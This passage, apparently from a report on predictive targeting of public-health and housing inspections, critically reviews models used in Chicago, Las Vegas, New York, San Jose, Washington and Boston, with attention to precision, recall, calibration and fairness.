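A ten-day delay is modest if every restaurant eventually gets a visit. But given the shortages the inspector general found, a restaurant near the bottom of the list might not get one.

The simulated order would also have been impossible to carry out. Kannan and colleagues found that it put all 99 of the purple group's visits among the first 234, or in about the first nine days. Purple inspectors would have had to do two months' work in that time and then sit idle. If the department gave some of those visits to other inspectors, those inspectors would cite fewer violations. At least part of the 7.4-day gain was therefore unachievable.

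### What the corrections cost

Singh and colleagues tried six ways to even out the schedule, four of which involved retraining the model. The simplest of those four left out the inspector groups. This reduced the gaps between areas but did not remove them, because other predictors, such as local burglary rates, can partly indicate which inspectors work in an area. More elaborate methods limited how closely the scores could follow the inspector groups, which reduced the gaps further but still left substantial ones.

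The other two methods keep the original model and change how the department uses it:

- **Scoring without the inspector:** the model learns from data that include the inspector groups, but the department sets those six terms to zero when it ranks sites. It can then decide later who makes each visit.
- **Sorting within each group:** each group keeps its own sites and its usual number of visits per day, and the model only changes the order of that group's list.

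Each correction slows detection somewhat. In these simulations, the original model had the shortest average time to detection, the city's actual schedule had the longest, and the corrected versions were in between. For the same loss of speed, changing how the model is used generally reduced differences between areas more than retraining it did. Neither of the two scheduling methods was clearly better than the other.

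Sorting restaurants within each group of inspectors doesn't require anyone to do two months' work in nine days. The gain is smaller than the original model's, but the department could more plausibly achieve it, although the simulation still ignores travel time. This method also compares each restaurant only with others that the same group inspects, so a restaurant doesn't move ahead of those in other groups just because its own inspectors are strict.

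### Whether Chicago still uses the model

The last clear evidence that Chicago used the model is from 2019, when Kannan and colleagues described it as current policy. By then its training data were out of date, because in July 2018 the city had adopted a new food code that replaced critical, serious and minor violations with new categories. Kannan and colleagues suggested matching the old violations to the new ones so that the city could retrain the model on both, since a single year under the new code might not provide enough data.

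In October 2021 Castañeda described how the department prioritized inspections. Castañeda listed suspected food poisoning, licences, complaints, re-inspections and routine visits, along with risk categories based on the type of food and how a business prepares it, but did not mention a predictive model. This is the most recent official account, but the omission is weak evidence that the city had dropped the model, because a short presentation could easily leave out a scheduling tool. At the time the department had 25 inspectors of the main grade and 14 vacancies.

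### A newer test in New York State

Newer methods can get more out of inspection records than Chicago's model did. In *Temporal Screening of High-Risk Food Service Inspections in New York State, 2023–2025*, Cai and Tsai (2026) backtested a model on 55,454 inspections of about 20,000 food businesses. They counted an inspection as high-risk if it found at least two critical violations, or at least one that the business had not corrected. They trained and adjusted the model on inspections through the end of 2024 and tested it on 8,484 inspections from 2025, of which 8.3% were high-risk.

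The model is a neural network that uses each business's past results and inspectors' comments from earlier visits. It flagged about 750 inspections, of which about 314 were high-risk. That is a precision of 41.8%, five times the base rate. It missed about 390 other high-risk inspections, so its recall was 44.5%. If inspectors had made the flagged visits first, they would have found 44.5% of the high-risk cases in the first 9% of their visits.

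These figures depend on a cutoff that Cai and Tsai chose to balance precision and recall, not to fit the number of inspectors. The predicted probabilities were well calibrated, differing from the observed rates by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

Logistic regression, the method Chicago used, had an average precision of about 0.23 across all levels of recall on the same data, compared with 0.42 for the neural network and 0.40 for the best standard alternative. Most of the network's advantage came from detailed inspection histories. Its average precision fell to 0.32 without the numerical history and to 0.39 without the written comments. The network was less reliable for businesses with few past inspections, which is a problem for any city where restaurants open and close often.

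The results are not directly comparable with Chicago's, because Cai and Tsai define a hit differently and did not measure time to detection. Their data also include re-inspections, about 14% of the total, which a department has to make anyway. The predictors do not include inspector group, but they do include county and city, so the scores could still reflect local differences in strictness. The labels have the same weakness as Chicago's, because they record what inspectors cited. Cai and Tsai call for trials in real inspection work, which would have to show that the model identifies dangerous kitchens and not just places where inspectors are strict.

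## Restaurants flagged from web searches and customer reviews

While Chicago was using its own model to rank every restaurant, it also tested FINDER, a system that flagged a few restaurants and left the rest unranked. FINDER uses web searches and phone locations to detect restaurants whose customers seem to be falling ill. Google built it and tested it with Harvard researchers and the health departments of Las Vegas and Chicago. Sadilek, Caty and colleagues (2018) report in *Machine-learned epidemiology* that inspectors found 52.3% of the flagged restaurants unsafe, compared with 22.7% of restaurants on routine visits.

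### From a search to a flag

FINDER first estimates the probability that a search is about food poisoning. The researchers trained this classifier on searches that led people to spend a long time on web pages about foodborne illness, with randomly chosen other searches as counterexamples. They tested it on 15,000 searches that three doctors and three people without medical training had judged independently. Its AUC was 0.85.

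The second step links searches to restaurants through the location records of people who had chosen to share them with Google. For each restaurant, FINDER calculates

$$\text{illness rate} = \frac{\text{visitors who searched about food poisoning within 3 days}}{\text{all visitors who shared their location}}$$

Someone who ate at three restaurants in those three days counts towards the rate of all three. The restaurant responsible should stand out because its other customers also fall ill. FINDER counts people instead of searches, so one medical student who searches 50 times doesn't look like an outbreak.

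Every morning, each health department received a list of restaurants whose signal passed a cutoff that Sadilek and colleagues call arbitrary. They had to keep the number of flags small because the departments could spare few visits. FINDER could have ranked every restaurant in a city by relative risk, but the test did not use it that way.

### The field test in Las Vegas and Chicago

Inspectors visited 61 flagged restaurants in Las Vegas between May and August 2016, and 71 in Chicago between November 2016 and March 2017. These 132 visits were 1.2% of all inspections in the two cities during the test. Inspectors did not know which visits FINDER had prompted. A restaurant counted as unsafe if its grade reflected any serious violation.

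| Comparison | Flagged restaurants found unsafe | Other restaurants found unsafe | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine visits, both cities | 69 of 132 (52.3%) | 2,154 of 9,495 (22.7%) | 3.16 (2.22–4.51) |
| – high-risk restaurants | 42 of 84 (50.0%) | 32.2% | 2.07 (1.35–3.20) |
| – medium-risk restaurants | 23 of 39 (59.0%) | 20.9% | 5.52 (2.84–10.76) |
| – low-risk restaurants | 4 of 9 (44.4%) | 7.3% | 7.65 (1.90–30.89) |
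| Complaint visits, Chicago only | 37 of 71 (52.1%) | 508 of 1,291 (39.4%) | 1.68 (1.04–2.71) |

The paper wrongly describes the flagged restaurants as 3.16 times as likely to be unsafe. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates differences in likelihood when events are common. The hit rate was 2.3 times that of routine inspections, partly because flagged restaurants were more often in the high-risk category, which covers places that cook, cool and reheat food. The 132 visits to flagged restaurants found 69 unsafe ones. Routine inspections of the same mix of risk categories would have found about 36, so the flags roughly doubled the number of hits.

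The advantage over complaints is smaller and less certain. The hit rate was about a third higher than for complaints, not 68% higher as the paper's introduction suggests, and the interval barely excludes no difference. Among high-risk restaurants, which made up 57 of the 71 flagged in Chicago, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sadilek and colleagues suggest that complaints might do worse because people tend to blame the last place they ate. FINDER attributed 38% of the apparent illnesses to an earlier restaurant, but that percentage is the system's own inference, and no laboratory test confirmed the source of any illness. The inspections confirmed only that the flagged restaurants had more violations.

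The comparison was not randomized and adjusted only for city and risk category, so flagged restaurants may have differed from the others in size or popularity. An earlier Las Vegas experiment had a stronger design. It tested nEmesis, a forerunner of FINDER that searched for signs of food poisoning in the tweets of people who had recently tweeted from a restaurant. For each flagged restaurant, the same inspector also visited a control restaurant of similar location, size, cuisine and permit type, without knowing which one had been flagged.

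Between January and March 2015, flagged restaurants averaged nine penalty points and controls averaged six, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019; Sadilek, Kautz and colleagues, 2017, *Deploying nEmesis*). Eleven flagged restaurants and seven controls received a grade of C or worse. The paper reports 71 restaurants in each group, while slides from the Southern Nevada Health District (2016) report 72. Both describe the difference in grades as a 64% improvement, but 11 is 57% more than seven, and a gap of four restaurants in groups this small could be due to chance.

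The nEmesis paper also forecasts that the system could prevent over 9,000 illnesses a year in Las Vegas, based on the department's 35,000 annual inspections. But the system found about 12 new tweets a day that strongly suggested food poisoning, or roughly 4,400 a year, which is too few flags to support that forecast.

### What a high hit rate leaves unknown

Inspectors found unsafe restaurants on 69 of the 132 visits prompted by FINDER, a precision of 52.3%. In the same months, they found 2,662 unsafe restaurants through other inspections in the two cities. FINDER therefore accounted for 2.5% of the unsafe restaurants that inspectors found, a share that excludes any restaurants they didn't inspect.

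Both cities are supposed to inspect every restaurant regularly, so the routine hit rate is closer to a base rate than it was for hazardous waste, and it allows a rough estimate of recall. The two cities together have about 31,000 food establishments. If 22.7% of them, or about 7,000, were unsafe at any one time, FINDER's 69 hits would give a recall of about 1%. Even if all 132 visits had found unsafe restaurants, recall would have been about 2%.

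Most of that shortfall comes from the cap on visits, so it doesn't show how many unsafe restaurants FINDER could detect if it raised more flags. The researchers could have measured this in the test, because inspectors also visited thousands of restaurants without a prompt from FINDER. By looking up each restaurant's illness rate on the day of its inspection, they could have calculated precision and recall at every possible cutoff. They don't report these figures, though they acknowledge that FINDER missed some violators that complaints revealed.

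A fair comparison of FINDER with Chicago's own model would use only the top 71 restaurants on the city's list, because FINDER flagged 71 in Chicago.

FINDER's coverage depends on how many customers share their location. Suppose 0.5% of people search about food poisoning in any three days, wherever they have eaten. Among 2,000 location-sharing visitors to a busy restaurant, that would mean about ten searchers, and chance alone would produce 20 or more only about once in 300 times. At a café with 40 such visitors, one searcher is enough to bring the rate to 2.5%, five times the normal level, but at least one would search by chance 18% of the time. If the café were making people ill and this doubled their search rate to 1%, there would still be a two-in-three chance that none of the 40 searched. FINDER can therefore miss a small restaurant even if its kitchen is dangerous, and it can't detect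 a dirty kitchen that hasn't yet made anyone ill.

Google has since announced, in *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps*, that it would store location histories on users' own devices, with any backups encrypted so that the company can't read them. The Map Room's *Google Timeline* (2024) dates the change to December 2024. Location History was already off by default. FINDER as tested relied on central location records, so it would now need a different design. It is unclear whether either city kept using it after the test. An article in the September 2025 *Journal of Environmental Health* still cites the 2018 results and gives no newer ones.

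### Customer reviews as a public alternative

A health department can read restaurant reviews without access to anyone's location history. New York City began doing so in a 2012–13 pilot. Software screened about 294,000 Yelp reviews and passed 893 to an epidemiologist, who judged 499 to be consistent with foodborne illness (Harrison, Jorder and colleagues, 2014, *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases*). Boston has also experimented with review data.

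Language models can now identify reviews that report stomach illness with high accuracy. Laurence, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Review GIDE*, tested models for the UK Health Security Agency on reviews containing words related to stomach illness. The best model scored 93.4% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. But even when a model classifies a review correctly, the customer may have blamed the wrong restaurant.

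Evidence that reviews predict inspection results is weaker. An early study of Seattle restaurants reported that the words in Yelp reviews predicted hygiene better than past inspections did. In *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, Altenburger and Ho (2019) found that the study had used only 612 of about 13,000 inspections, half with extremely bad scores and half with perfect ones. The inspections with perfect scores also came disproportionately from the same few restaurants. When Altenburger and Ho drew those inspections at random instead, the accuracy of predictions from review words fell from 83% to 69%, below the 71% for predictions from inspection history. On the full data, adding reviews to what the department already knew did not improve predictions.

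*Investigating the Association Between Text-Based Indications of Foodborne Illness from Yelp Reviews* (Shaveet, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared Yelp reviews with inspection scores in 725 New York census tracts in 2023 and found almost no correlation (0.03). This is a poor test of whether reviews can identify a bad restaurant, because it averages over neighbourhoods. It also averages how strongly the suspicious reviews suggested illness rather than counting them. The researchers plan to repeat the analysis for individual restaurants. They note that the Bronx and Staten Island have few reviews, which would make problems there harder to detect.

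Reviews may be more useful for particular kinds of violation. Chiara Farronato and Georgios Zervas found that New York reviews contained information about pests, spoiled food and food temperature, but little about problems that diners can't see (*Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?*, INFORMS, 2026). An overall inspection score combines both kinds of violation, which might explain why reviews predict it poorly.

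### Adding reviews to an inspection schedule

Pests are the main test case in Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, a simulation on past data from Santa Clara County, California. Their system updates a restaurant's risk score whenever a new review appears:

$$\text{risk} = (100 - S)\,e^{-0.01t} + B$$

$S$ is the last inspection score out of 100, $t$ is the number of days since that inspection, and $B$ is the sum of the points from safety-related reviews posted since then. A language model identifies these reviews, and each adds ten times the model's confidence (up to 1) times a severity of 6 to 9.

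Reviews can outweigh the inspection record. A restaurant with a poor score of 72 starts with 28 points from its record, which halve every 69 days, while a single report of food poisoning can add nearly 90 points. A corroboration rule therefore cuts the weight of a lone review to 30% if the last inspection score was 90 or higher, or to 60% if the review is both severe and unambiguous.

The study has two separate evaluations, and only the smaller one uses reviews.

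| | Large backtest | Closure cases |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 7,953 routine inspections | 8 closures for vermin, 6–7 comparison restaurants |
| Evidence used | Last inspection score only | Last inspection score and reviews |
| Precision | Not reported | 70%, or 78% with the corroboration rule |
| Recall | 49.0% of major violations | 7 of 8 closures |
| Timing | 260.7 days to detection on average | Flagged 117 days before closure on average |

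In the backtest, the system selected 30% of facilities. Bhat and colleagues report that it found major violations 69 days sooner on average than visiting the longest-uninspected facilities first, which took 329.7 days. But the older method visited every facility and caught 89.7% of the violations, while the system's average leaves out the violations it missed. If the older method took more than about 413 days on average to find the violations that only it caught, the 69-day advantage would disappear.

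Precision can be compared indirectly by dividing recall by the share of facilities visited, which gives the ratio of precision to the base rate. For the system, this ratio is 49/30, or about 1.6. A simpler rule in the same backtest selected every facility with a last score below 90. It caught 65% of violations by visiting 36% of facilities, a ratio of about 1.8. The simpler rule therefore seems to have been more precise, though it took longer to find violations, at 312.3 days on average.

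In the eight closure cases, the system flagged none of the restaurants from their inspection scores alone and seven once it included reviews. But Bhat and colleagues' own figures show that seven of the eight restaurants had last scored below 90, so the simple rule would have selected them. This contradicts their conclusion that no score based on history could have anticipated these closures. With reviews, the system did flag the one restaurant the rule would have missed, which had scored 91.

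The 78% precision would not hold across a whole county, because more than half of the restaurants in this test later closed. The final version of the system flagged two of the six comparison restaurants. Suppose a county has 1,000 restaurants and will close ten of them. If the system also flagged a third of the others, as it did in the test, its precision would be under 3%. Six restaurants are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably, but even if the rate were 4%, precision would be only about 18%. The comparison restaurants were also chosen for their high inspection scores, so the test, like the early Seattle study, left out ordinary restaurants between the two extremes.

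The lead time is also hard to interpret. One restaurant was flagged 126 days before the county closed it for vermin, but the review that led to the flag described undercooked chicken and a later illness. An inspector who responded immediately might have found no vermin.

Bhat and colleagues disclose many of the limits. They describe the closure cases as a case study and acknowledge that they used the same eight closures to tune the weight given to reviews. They checked the language model's classifications on only 30 reviews, and no inspector has used the system. An early version also counted reviews from before the last inspection, which inflated one lead time by 100 days and credited the system with a closure it had missed.

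They also point out that closures are an ambiguous test of whether a flag was right, because a restaurant that fixes a real problem before an inspector arrives looks the same in the records as a false alarm. One of the two flagged comparison restaurants raised its score from 84 to 100 at an inspection soon after the reviews appeared, which could mean either that it had fixed a problem or that the flag was wrong.

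Bhat and colleagues propose settling the question with a prospective test in which a health department sends inspectors to some flagged restaurants, withholds the other flags, and compares the findings. Random assignment would make the two groups comparable. The department would also need to inspect some unflagged restaurants at the same time, as the Las Vegas experiment did, to learn whether inspections of flagged restaurants find more violations than ordinary inspections.

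## Housing and rat inspections in San Jose, Chicago and Washington

In 2017 San Jose and Washington, D.C., each field-tested a model by sending inspectors to lower-ranked places as well as those at the top of its list. San Jose's researchers reported that the visits confirmed their model's accuracy. In Washington, inspectors found rats no more often on high-scoring blocks than on blocks with medium scores. Chicago, which wanted to predict lead poisoning, could check its predictions for low-scoring homes without inspecting them, because most of the children had a blood test anyway.

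### San Jose's inspection tiers

San Jose's code enforcement office inspects apartment buildings, hotels and similar properties with at least three units. Until 2015 it inspected all of them every five to six years. On the city auditor's recommendation, it then sorted them into three tiers, so that inspectors would visit buildings with poor records more often and check more of their units. The rules and unit counts in the table come from *Code 101*, a City of San José slide presentation. The last column divides the share of units inspected by the length of the cycle.

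| Tier | Inspection cycle | Share of units inspected | Units in the tier | Chance of an inspection per unit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best record) | 6 years | 10% | 33,059 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 5 years | 25% | 46,183 | 5% |
| 3 (worst record) | 3 years | 50% | 23,991 | 16.7% |

A unit in Tier 3 is ten times as likely to be inspected in a given year as one in Tier 1. Tier 3 has 23% of the units but gets about 58% of the routine unit inspections. These figures leave out complaint visits and some extra inspections in low-income areas. The higher fees in riskier tiers also give owners a reason to make repairs, which a ranking alone would not do.

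### Scoring each property

In *Data Analytics Efforts*, San Jose's budget director told the city council that staff were working on a model to help inspectors prioritize properties, and that it might later help assign the tiers (Maguire, 2016). Data Science for Social Good (DSSG), the fellowship programme behind the early EPA prototype, then developed a model with the city.

DSSG's *Data-Driven Inspections for Safer Housing in San Jose, California* describes two weaknesses of the tiers. The city based them solely on past inspections and violations, and it reviewed each property only every three to six years. The model also used building permits, house prices, census data and violations at nearby properties. About 55% of the properties it ranked highest had gone five years without a building permit, compared with just under 30% of the others. City staff explained that every apartment building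 needs some work in that time, so the owners had either neglected the work or done it without a permit.

Individual scores can improve on tiers because they separate buildings within a tier and can change between reviews. Suppose two Tier 3 buildings have equally bad records, but one has new wiring under a recent permit and the other has had no permit for a decade. The model would probably rank the second one as riskier. If a Tier 1 building goes years without a visit while inspectors find more and more violations on its street, its score can rise at the next update, but its tier normally stays the same until the six-year cycle ends.

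The model predicts serious violations, such as fire hazards and exposed wiring, but not lesser ones, such as cars parked in front yards. According to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Finding the Rat*, the developers used site visits and inspectors' notes to improve how well the model separates the worst hazards from the rest.

DSSG first measured precision among the top 300 properties, about three months' work for the inspectors. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) used the top 500. Its data covered 4,593 properties, with a base rate of 43%. If that rate held across all of them, about 1,975 would be in violation, and 500 visits could find at most about a quarter of those.

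In backtests, the model's precision was 30% higher than that of the tiers. Inspectors had found serious violations at 59% of properties since the tiers began, so the model's precision would be about 77%, and its recall at 500 visits would be about 19%.

The tiers may have brought a gain of similar size on their own. The hit rate was 46% before the city introduced them and 59% afterward, a relative increase of 28%. But inspectors under the tiers also check more units in the riskiest buildings, which gives them more chances to find something, so part of the increase may come from more thorough visits rather than better targeting. Precision at 500 also counts a triplex and a complex with hundreds of units equally, although far more people live in the complex.

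### The 2017 field trial

For the field trial, DSSG made one list of the 400 properties with the highest scores and another of the 400 that the city would otherwise have inspected, based on tier and time since the last visit. The lists shared about 200 properties, so together they contained about 600. The city planned to choose its inspections from these 600 through December 2017.

If the true hit rates were 77% for the model's list and 59% for the city's, the model's list would contain 72 more properties with violations. The 200 shared properties contribute equally to both lists, so the whole difference would have to come from the other 200 on each. The hit rates for those would differ by 36 percentage points, twice the gap between the full lists. A trial can detect a gap that large with far fewer visits by concentrating on the properties where the two methods disagree.

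Lamba and colleagues report that the four-month trial confirmed the model's predictive accuracy, but they give no hit rate for either list. The 30% gain therefore comes only from the backtest.

It is unclear whether San Jose ever used the model in routine work. DSSG expected to hand it over after the trial, and the city's inspectors planned to use the findings when they reviewed the tiers that autumn. The current rules in City of San José's *Inspection Service Tiers* still assign buildings by past violations, late repairs and verified complaints, and do not mention a predictive model.

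### Equal recall across neighbourhoods

San Jose's early models had higher recall in neighbourhoods with a median income above $55,000 than in poorer ones, so a tenant in a dangerous building was less likely to get an inspection if the neighbourhood was poor. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani tested how much accuracy the models would lose if this difference were removed without adding visits (*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, 2020).

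They ranked the properties in each group separately. Using past data, they calculated the share of the group's violators that inspectors would have found by each point in its ranking. They then merged the two rankings in order of that share and took the first 500 properties. Visiting the resulting number of properties in each group, perhaps 270 and 230, would have produced equal recall. They then applied those numbers to a later period not used in the calculation.

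The adjustment greatly reduced the disparity and changed precision by less than one percentage point, or fewer than five hits in 500 visits. The change in precision could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss of precision was small partly because capacity was limited. When an agency can visit only the top of a list, violators are common both just above and just below the cutoff. Suppose the adjustment moves 40 visits from richer to poorer areas, and the chance of a serious violation is 62% at the properties dropped and 57% at those added. The agency would expect to find two fewer violators, which lowers precision by 0.4 percentage points. They expect the loss could be larger for an agency that works further down its list, or where the model predicts much less well for one group.

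Other methods did worse in San Jose. Lamba and colleagues found that removing neighbourhood income from the data changed neither fairness nor precision, probably because other predictors carried much of the same information. Neither changing the mix of training examples nor adding a fairness rule to the training produced equal recall. The fairness rule failed because it equalized errors around a default cutoff of 0.5, while the city would inspect the top 500 properties. Training separate models for richer and poorer areas lowered precision considerably and reversed the disparity, perhaps because 4,593 properties were too few to split.

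The 43% base rate is close to the city's earlier hit rate, which suggests that all of these tests used only properties that inspectors had visited. If so, the method equalized recall only among violators that the city could have known about. If inspectors had overlooked more violations in poor areas, true recall there would still be lower.

### Lead poisoning in Chicago

Chicago's health department usually inspects a home for lead after a child's blood test shows exposure. By then the damage may be permanent, because no known treatment reverses the effects. The city had more than a million homes, most of them built before the 1978 ban on lead paint, but carried out only 567 lead inspections in 2017. Researchers and the department therefore built a model to identify children at risk early enough to inspect their homes before they were exposed.

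A hit here is a child who later has an elevated blood lead level, which the study defined as 6 micrograms per decilitre or more. Because children have blood tests whether or not their homes are inspected, the study largely avoids the problem of selective labels and can estimate recall as well as precision.

In *Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Childhood Lead Poisoning*, Potash, Ghani and colleagues (2020) backtested the model on 6,812 children born in 2013 and enrolled in a nutrition programme for low-income families. They trained a random forest on about 195,000 children born earlier, using more than 1,000 predictors, including past blood tests in the area, the age and value of the housing, and building violations. For comparison, they adapted a simple regression already used in North Carolina, based on housing age, local income, racial make-up and neighbourhood.

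| Share of children selected | Precision, random forest | Precision, regression | Recall, random forest | Recall, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.5% | 7.8% | 16.2% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 9.4% | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| 20% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 42.4% | 38.4% |

With 5% selected, the random forest found twice as many of the children with elevated lead as the regression did, about 44 of 271 compared with 22. With 20% selected, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The AUCs were also fairly close, at 0.69 and 0.64. The random forest's advantage matters most to a department that can inspect only a few homes. Selecting 20% would mean visiting about 1,360 homes for a single year's births, more than twice as many lead inspections as the whole city carried out in 2017.

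Only 4.9% of the tested children had elevated lead, so with perfect prediction, inspections for 5% of the children could have reached almost all of them. At that level, the random forest missed 84% of the children with elevated lead, mainly because lead poisoning is hard to predict rather than because the city had too few inspectors.

Precision also depends on how common lead poisoning is. Among the 5% of children the model ranked highest, precision fell from 22.5% for those born in 2010 to about 15% for those born in 2013, while the base rate fell from 8.5% to 4.9%. Relative to the base rate, however, precision rose from 2.6 times to about 3.2 times, so the model did not get worse at ranking.

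### The effect of missing blood tests

Of the 6,812 children, 1,263 (18.5%) had no blood test result, and Hispanic children were more likely than others to have a result. Potash and colleagues repeated the analysis under a range of assumptions about the missing results and found that the models' performance was robust. Children without a result had lower predicted risk on average.

The missing tests could mean that recall and precision were lower than reported. If elevated lead was as common among untested children as among tested ones, there would be about 62 more cases. If none of these were in the random forest's top 5%, its recall would fall from 16% to about 13%. The precision figures imply that about 57 of the roughly 341 children in the top 5% were not tested. If none of those 57 had elevated lead, precision would also fall to about 13%. Recall could be lower still if elevated lead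 was much more common among untested children, but the missing tests leave far less uncertainty than a typical set of inspection records does.

### From a prediction to an inspection

Between October 2016 and September 2017, the health department offered inspections to 478 higher-risk families with babies under 12 months old. Of these, 27 inspections (about 6%) took place, three of them at a different address from the one the model had scored.

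Inspectors found lead paint hazards in 20 of the 27 homes (74%). Potash and colleagues estimate that 57% of homes in the study population had such hazards, while inspectors found them in 84% of inspections prompted by a child's blood test. With only 27 visits, the true rate among homes the model chose could be from about 55% to 87%, so the pilot can't establish that the model beat random selection.

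Low uptake limits the programme far more than the model's errors do. If 6% of families in the top 5% accepted an inspection, and those families were typical of the group, the visits would reach about 1% of the children who later had elevated lead. Among families who had already learned of a high blood test, 58% accepted. Even a completed inspection may not prevent exposure, because repairs took ten months on average and a Cincinnati trial of home lead treatment found no significant overall reduction in children's blood lead.

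In 2020 the researchers said they were setting up the system to give predictions to doctors, community health workers and local organizations. It is unclear whether the system is still running.

### Rats in Washington

In Washington, residents report rats through 311, the city's service request system, and inspectors then search the block for burrows. In a typical month, requests come from about 3% of the city's census blocks, and some residents are much more likely to call than others. The Lab @ DC, a research team in the city government, built its rat model to find infestations that nobody had reported.

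Because the training data could be biased, Casey and colleagues trained the model to predict whether inspectors would find burrows after a call, not whether anyone would call. They also left out predictors based on past calls and used features of the surroundings, such as population density, building age and alley condition.

The rodent control team could add 100 inspections to its workload. Casey and colleagues chose blocks with predicted probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9, rather than the 100 highest-scoring blocks, to test whether inspectors would find burrows more often as the score rose. They left out lower-scoring blocks to avoid sending inspectors where there were probably no burrows. They calculated that 25 blocks in each band of scores would give them a 78% chance of detecting a difference in how often inspectors found burrows between the highest and lowest bands.

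Code enforcement inspectors made the visits in October and November 2017. The table compares their results with what pest controllers found when they answered new 311 requests in the same weeks.

| Predicted probability | Expected if well calibrated | Burrows found in the field test | Burrows found after new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | About 55% | 48% | 56% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | About 85% | 46% | 74% |

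In the field test, the two middle bands gave similar results to the others, so the ranking was useless within the range tested. The scores were also badly calibrated. For new requests, the hit rate rose with the score, although the top band's hit rate was lower than predicted.

The overall hit rate is stronger evidence of poor calibration than the difference between bands. If the blocks were spread evenly across the range, inspectors using a calibrated model would have found burrows on about 70 of the 100, but they found them on 48. But with only about 25 blocks per band, the test could easily have missed a modest rise in the hit rate across bands, perhaps even one as steep as the rise from 56% to 74%.

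Using different inspectors does not explain the result. During the test, residents happened to request visits to 25 of the 100 blocks, so both teams inspected those separately. Pest controllers found burrows on 16 and code enforcement inspectors on 14, with 11 in common. The teams disagreed about eight blocks, so a single inspection can be unreliable. But if the code inspectors missed burrows at the same rate everywhere, correcting for it would raise the 48% only to about 55%.

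A likelier explanation is that the model was trained only on blocks where a resident had complained, usually after seeing a rat. It learned which of those complaints would lead to burrows, but not how strongly a complaint itself indicates them. Old buildings and dirty alleys may be much weaker evidence of burrows on blocks where nobody has complained. Leaving call history out of the predictors could not fix this, because the calls had already determined which blocks were in the data.

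### What visits below the top show, and what they cost

Inspectors found burrows on lower-scoring blocks as often as on blocks with scores above 0.8, which showed that the ranking was faulty as well as the probabilities. If they had visited only the blocks with scores above 0.8 and found burrows on 46%, the city would have learned only that those scores were too high, and it might have lowered the probabilities and kept the ranking.

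If the scores had been accurate, the city would have given up about 15 hits to test them, since 100 blocks from the top band would have included about 85 with burrows instead of 70. It actually gave up none, because the top band did no better than the rest. Such a test therefore loses the fewest hits when the model is bad, which is when an agency most needs the test.

Nobody in the test visited blocks with scores below 0.5, so the city could not estimate how many infested blocks the model would miss, or whether 48% was better than visiting blocks at random. San Jose's trial did include lower-ranked properties, because its comparison list had about 200 that the model had ranked below its top 400. The city would have inspected those properties anyway, so including them required no extra inspections.

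Washington's rodent team decided not to use the model for proactive inspections, according to The Lab @ DC's *Can we predict where to find rats?*. The model ranked complaints well, but the team found that this would not improve its work much. That is probably because inspectors respond to complaints anyway, so a ranking would mainly change the order of visits.

Students later built a new model for The Lab. The model, University of Pennsylvania's *RATScreener*, estimates the chance of finding rats on a given block. But The 51st's *D.C.'s war on rats reaches new heights* reports that the pilot Washington's mayor announced in April 2026 was a campaign of poison and birth control in three neighbourhoods known for rats. The article doesn't mention a predictive model. Inspectors treated 25,720 burrows across the city in 2025, according to DC Health.

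The Lab @ DC's *Can we predict housing code violations?* reports a worse result for rental housing. In 2018 inspectors visited 260 properties where a model predicted violations and found violations at 24% of them. The housing agency's random inspections found violations 50% of the time. The comparison may be unfair, because inspectors saw only the outsides of the 260 buildings and most violations may be indoors. The Lab also suspects a change in how staff entered data, but it could not determine why the model did poorly.

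Without the random inspections, the agency would have had no benchmark for the 24% and might have thought it was a reasonable hit rate. The agency did not adopt the model, but it did adopt the project's automated way to choose properties at random. Until then, an employee had picked them by hand from a spreadsheet.

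## Restaurant inspectors in Boston who could overrule the list

Boston's restaurant inspectors each decided visit by visit whether to follow the algorithms, whereas Washington's rodent team made a single decision for everyone not to use its model. In early 2016, Boston gave inspectors lists that mixed restaurants they had chosen themselves with restaurants chosen by two algorithms. The algorithms' restaurants had over 50% more violations than the inspectors' own, but inspectors were only about half as likely to visit them.

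*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of this field test. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues wrote two earlier drafts. The 2022 draft, of the same title, gives detailed figures, and the 2019 draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, identifies the city as Boston.

### The contest that supplied the model

One of the two algorithms came from a public contest that Harvard economists and Yelp held with the city in 2015. Contestants received 34,879 past inspections and an archive of Yelp reviews, and tried to predict how many violations inspectors would find at each restaurant. First prize was $3,000. More than 700 people signed up and 23 submitted final algorithms, as Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues report in *Crowdsourcing City Government* (2016).

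Boston weights violations by severity. A minor one, such as a building defect, counts for one point, a major one, such as fruit flies, for two, and a severe one, such as poor refrigeration, for five. The organisers scored each entry by comparing its predicted points for a restaurant, $\hat{Y}_i$, with the points inspectors later found, $Y_i$:

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log(\hat{Y}_i+1)-\log(Y_i+1)\right)^2}$$

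The contest's scoring formula uses logarithms, so it penalises predicting 2 points for a restaurant that has 5 as much as predicting 5 for one that has 11. It also penalises errors at clean restaurants that would never make the top of a list. An entry could therefore win without being the best at finding the worst kitchens.

The contest was a stricter test than a backtest because contestants had to forecast inspections that had not happened yet. They submitted final predictions by 7 July 2015, and the organisers compared these with what inspectors found over the next six weeks (Bull, Slavitt and Lipstein, 2016, *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd to Increase Capacity for Data Science*).

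In those weeks inspectors visited 364 restaurants and found violations worth 3,604 points. Glaeser and colleagues estimated that, with the same number of visits, inspectors would have found 5,406 points (50% more) using the winning algorithm and 4,756 (32% more) using the runner-up. These gains are simulated, because the algorithms would have picked some restaurants that nobody inspected in those weeks.

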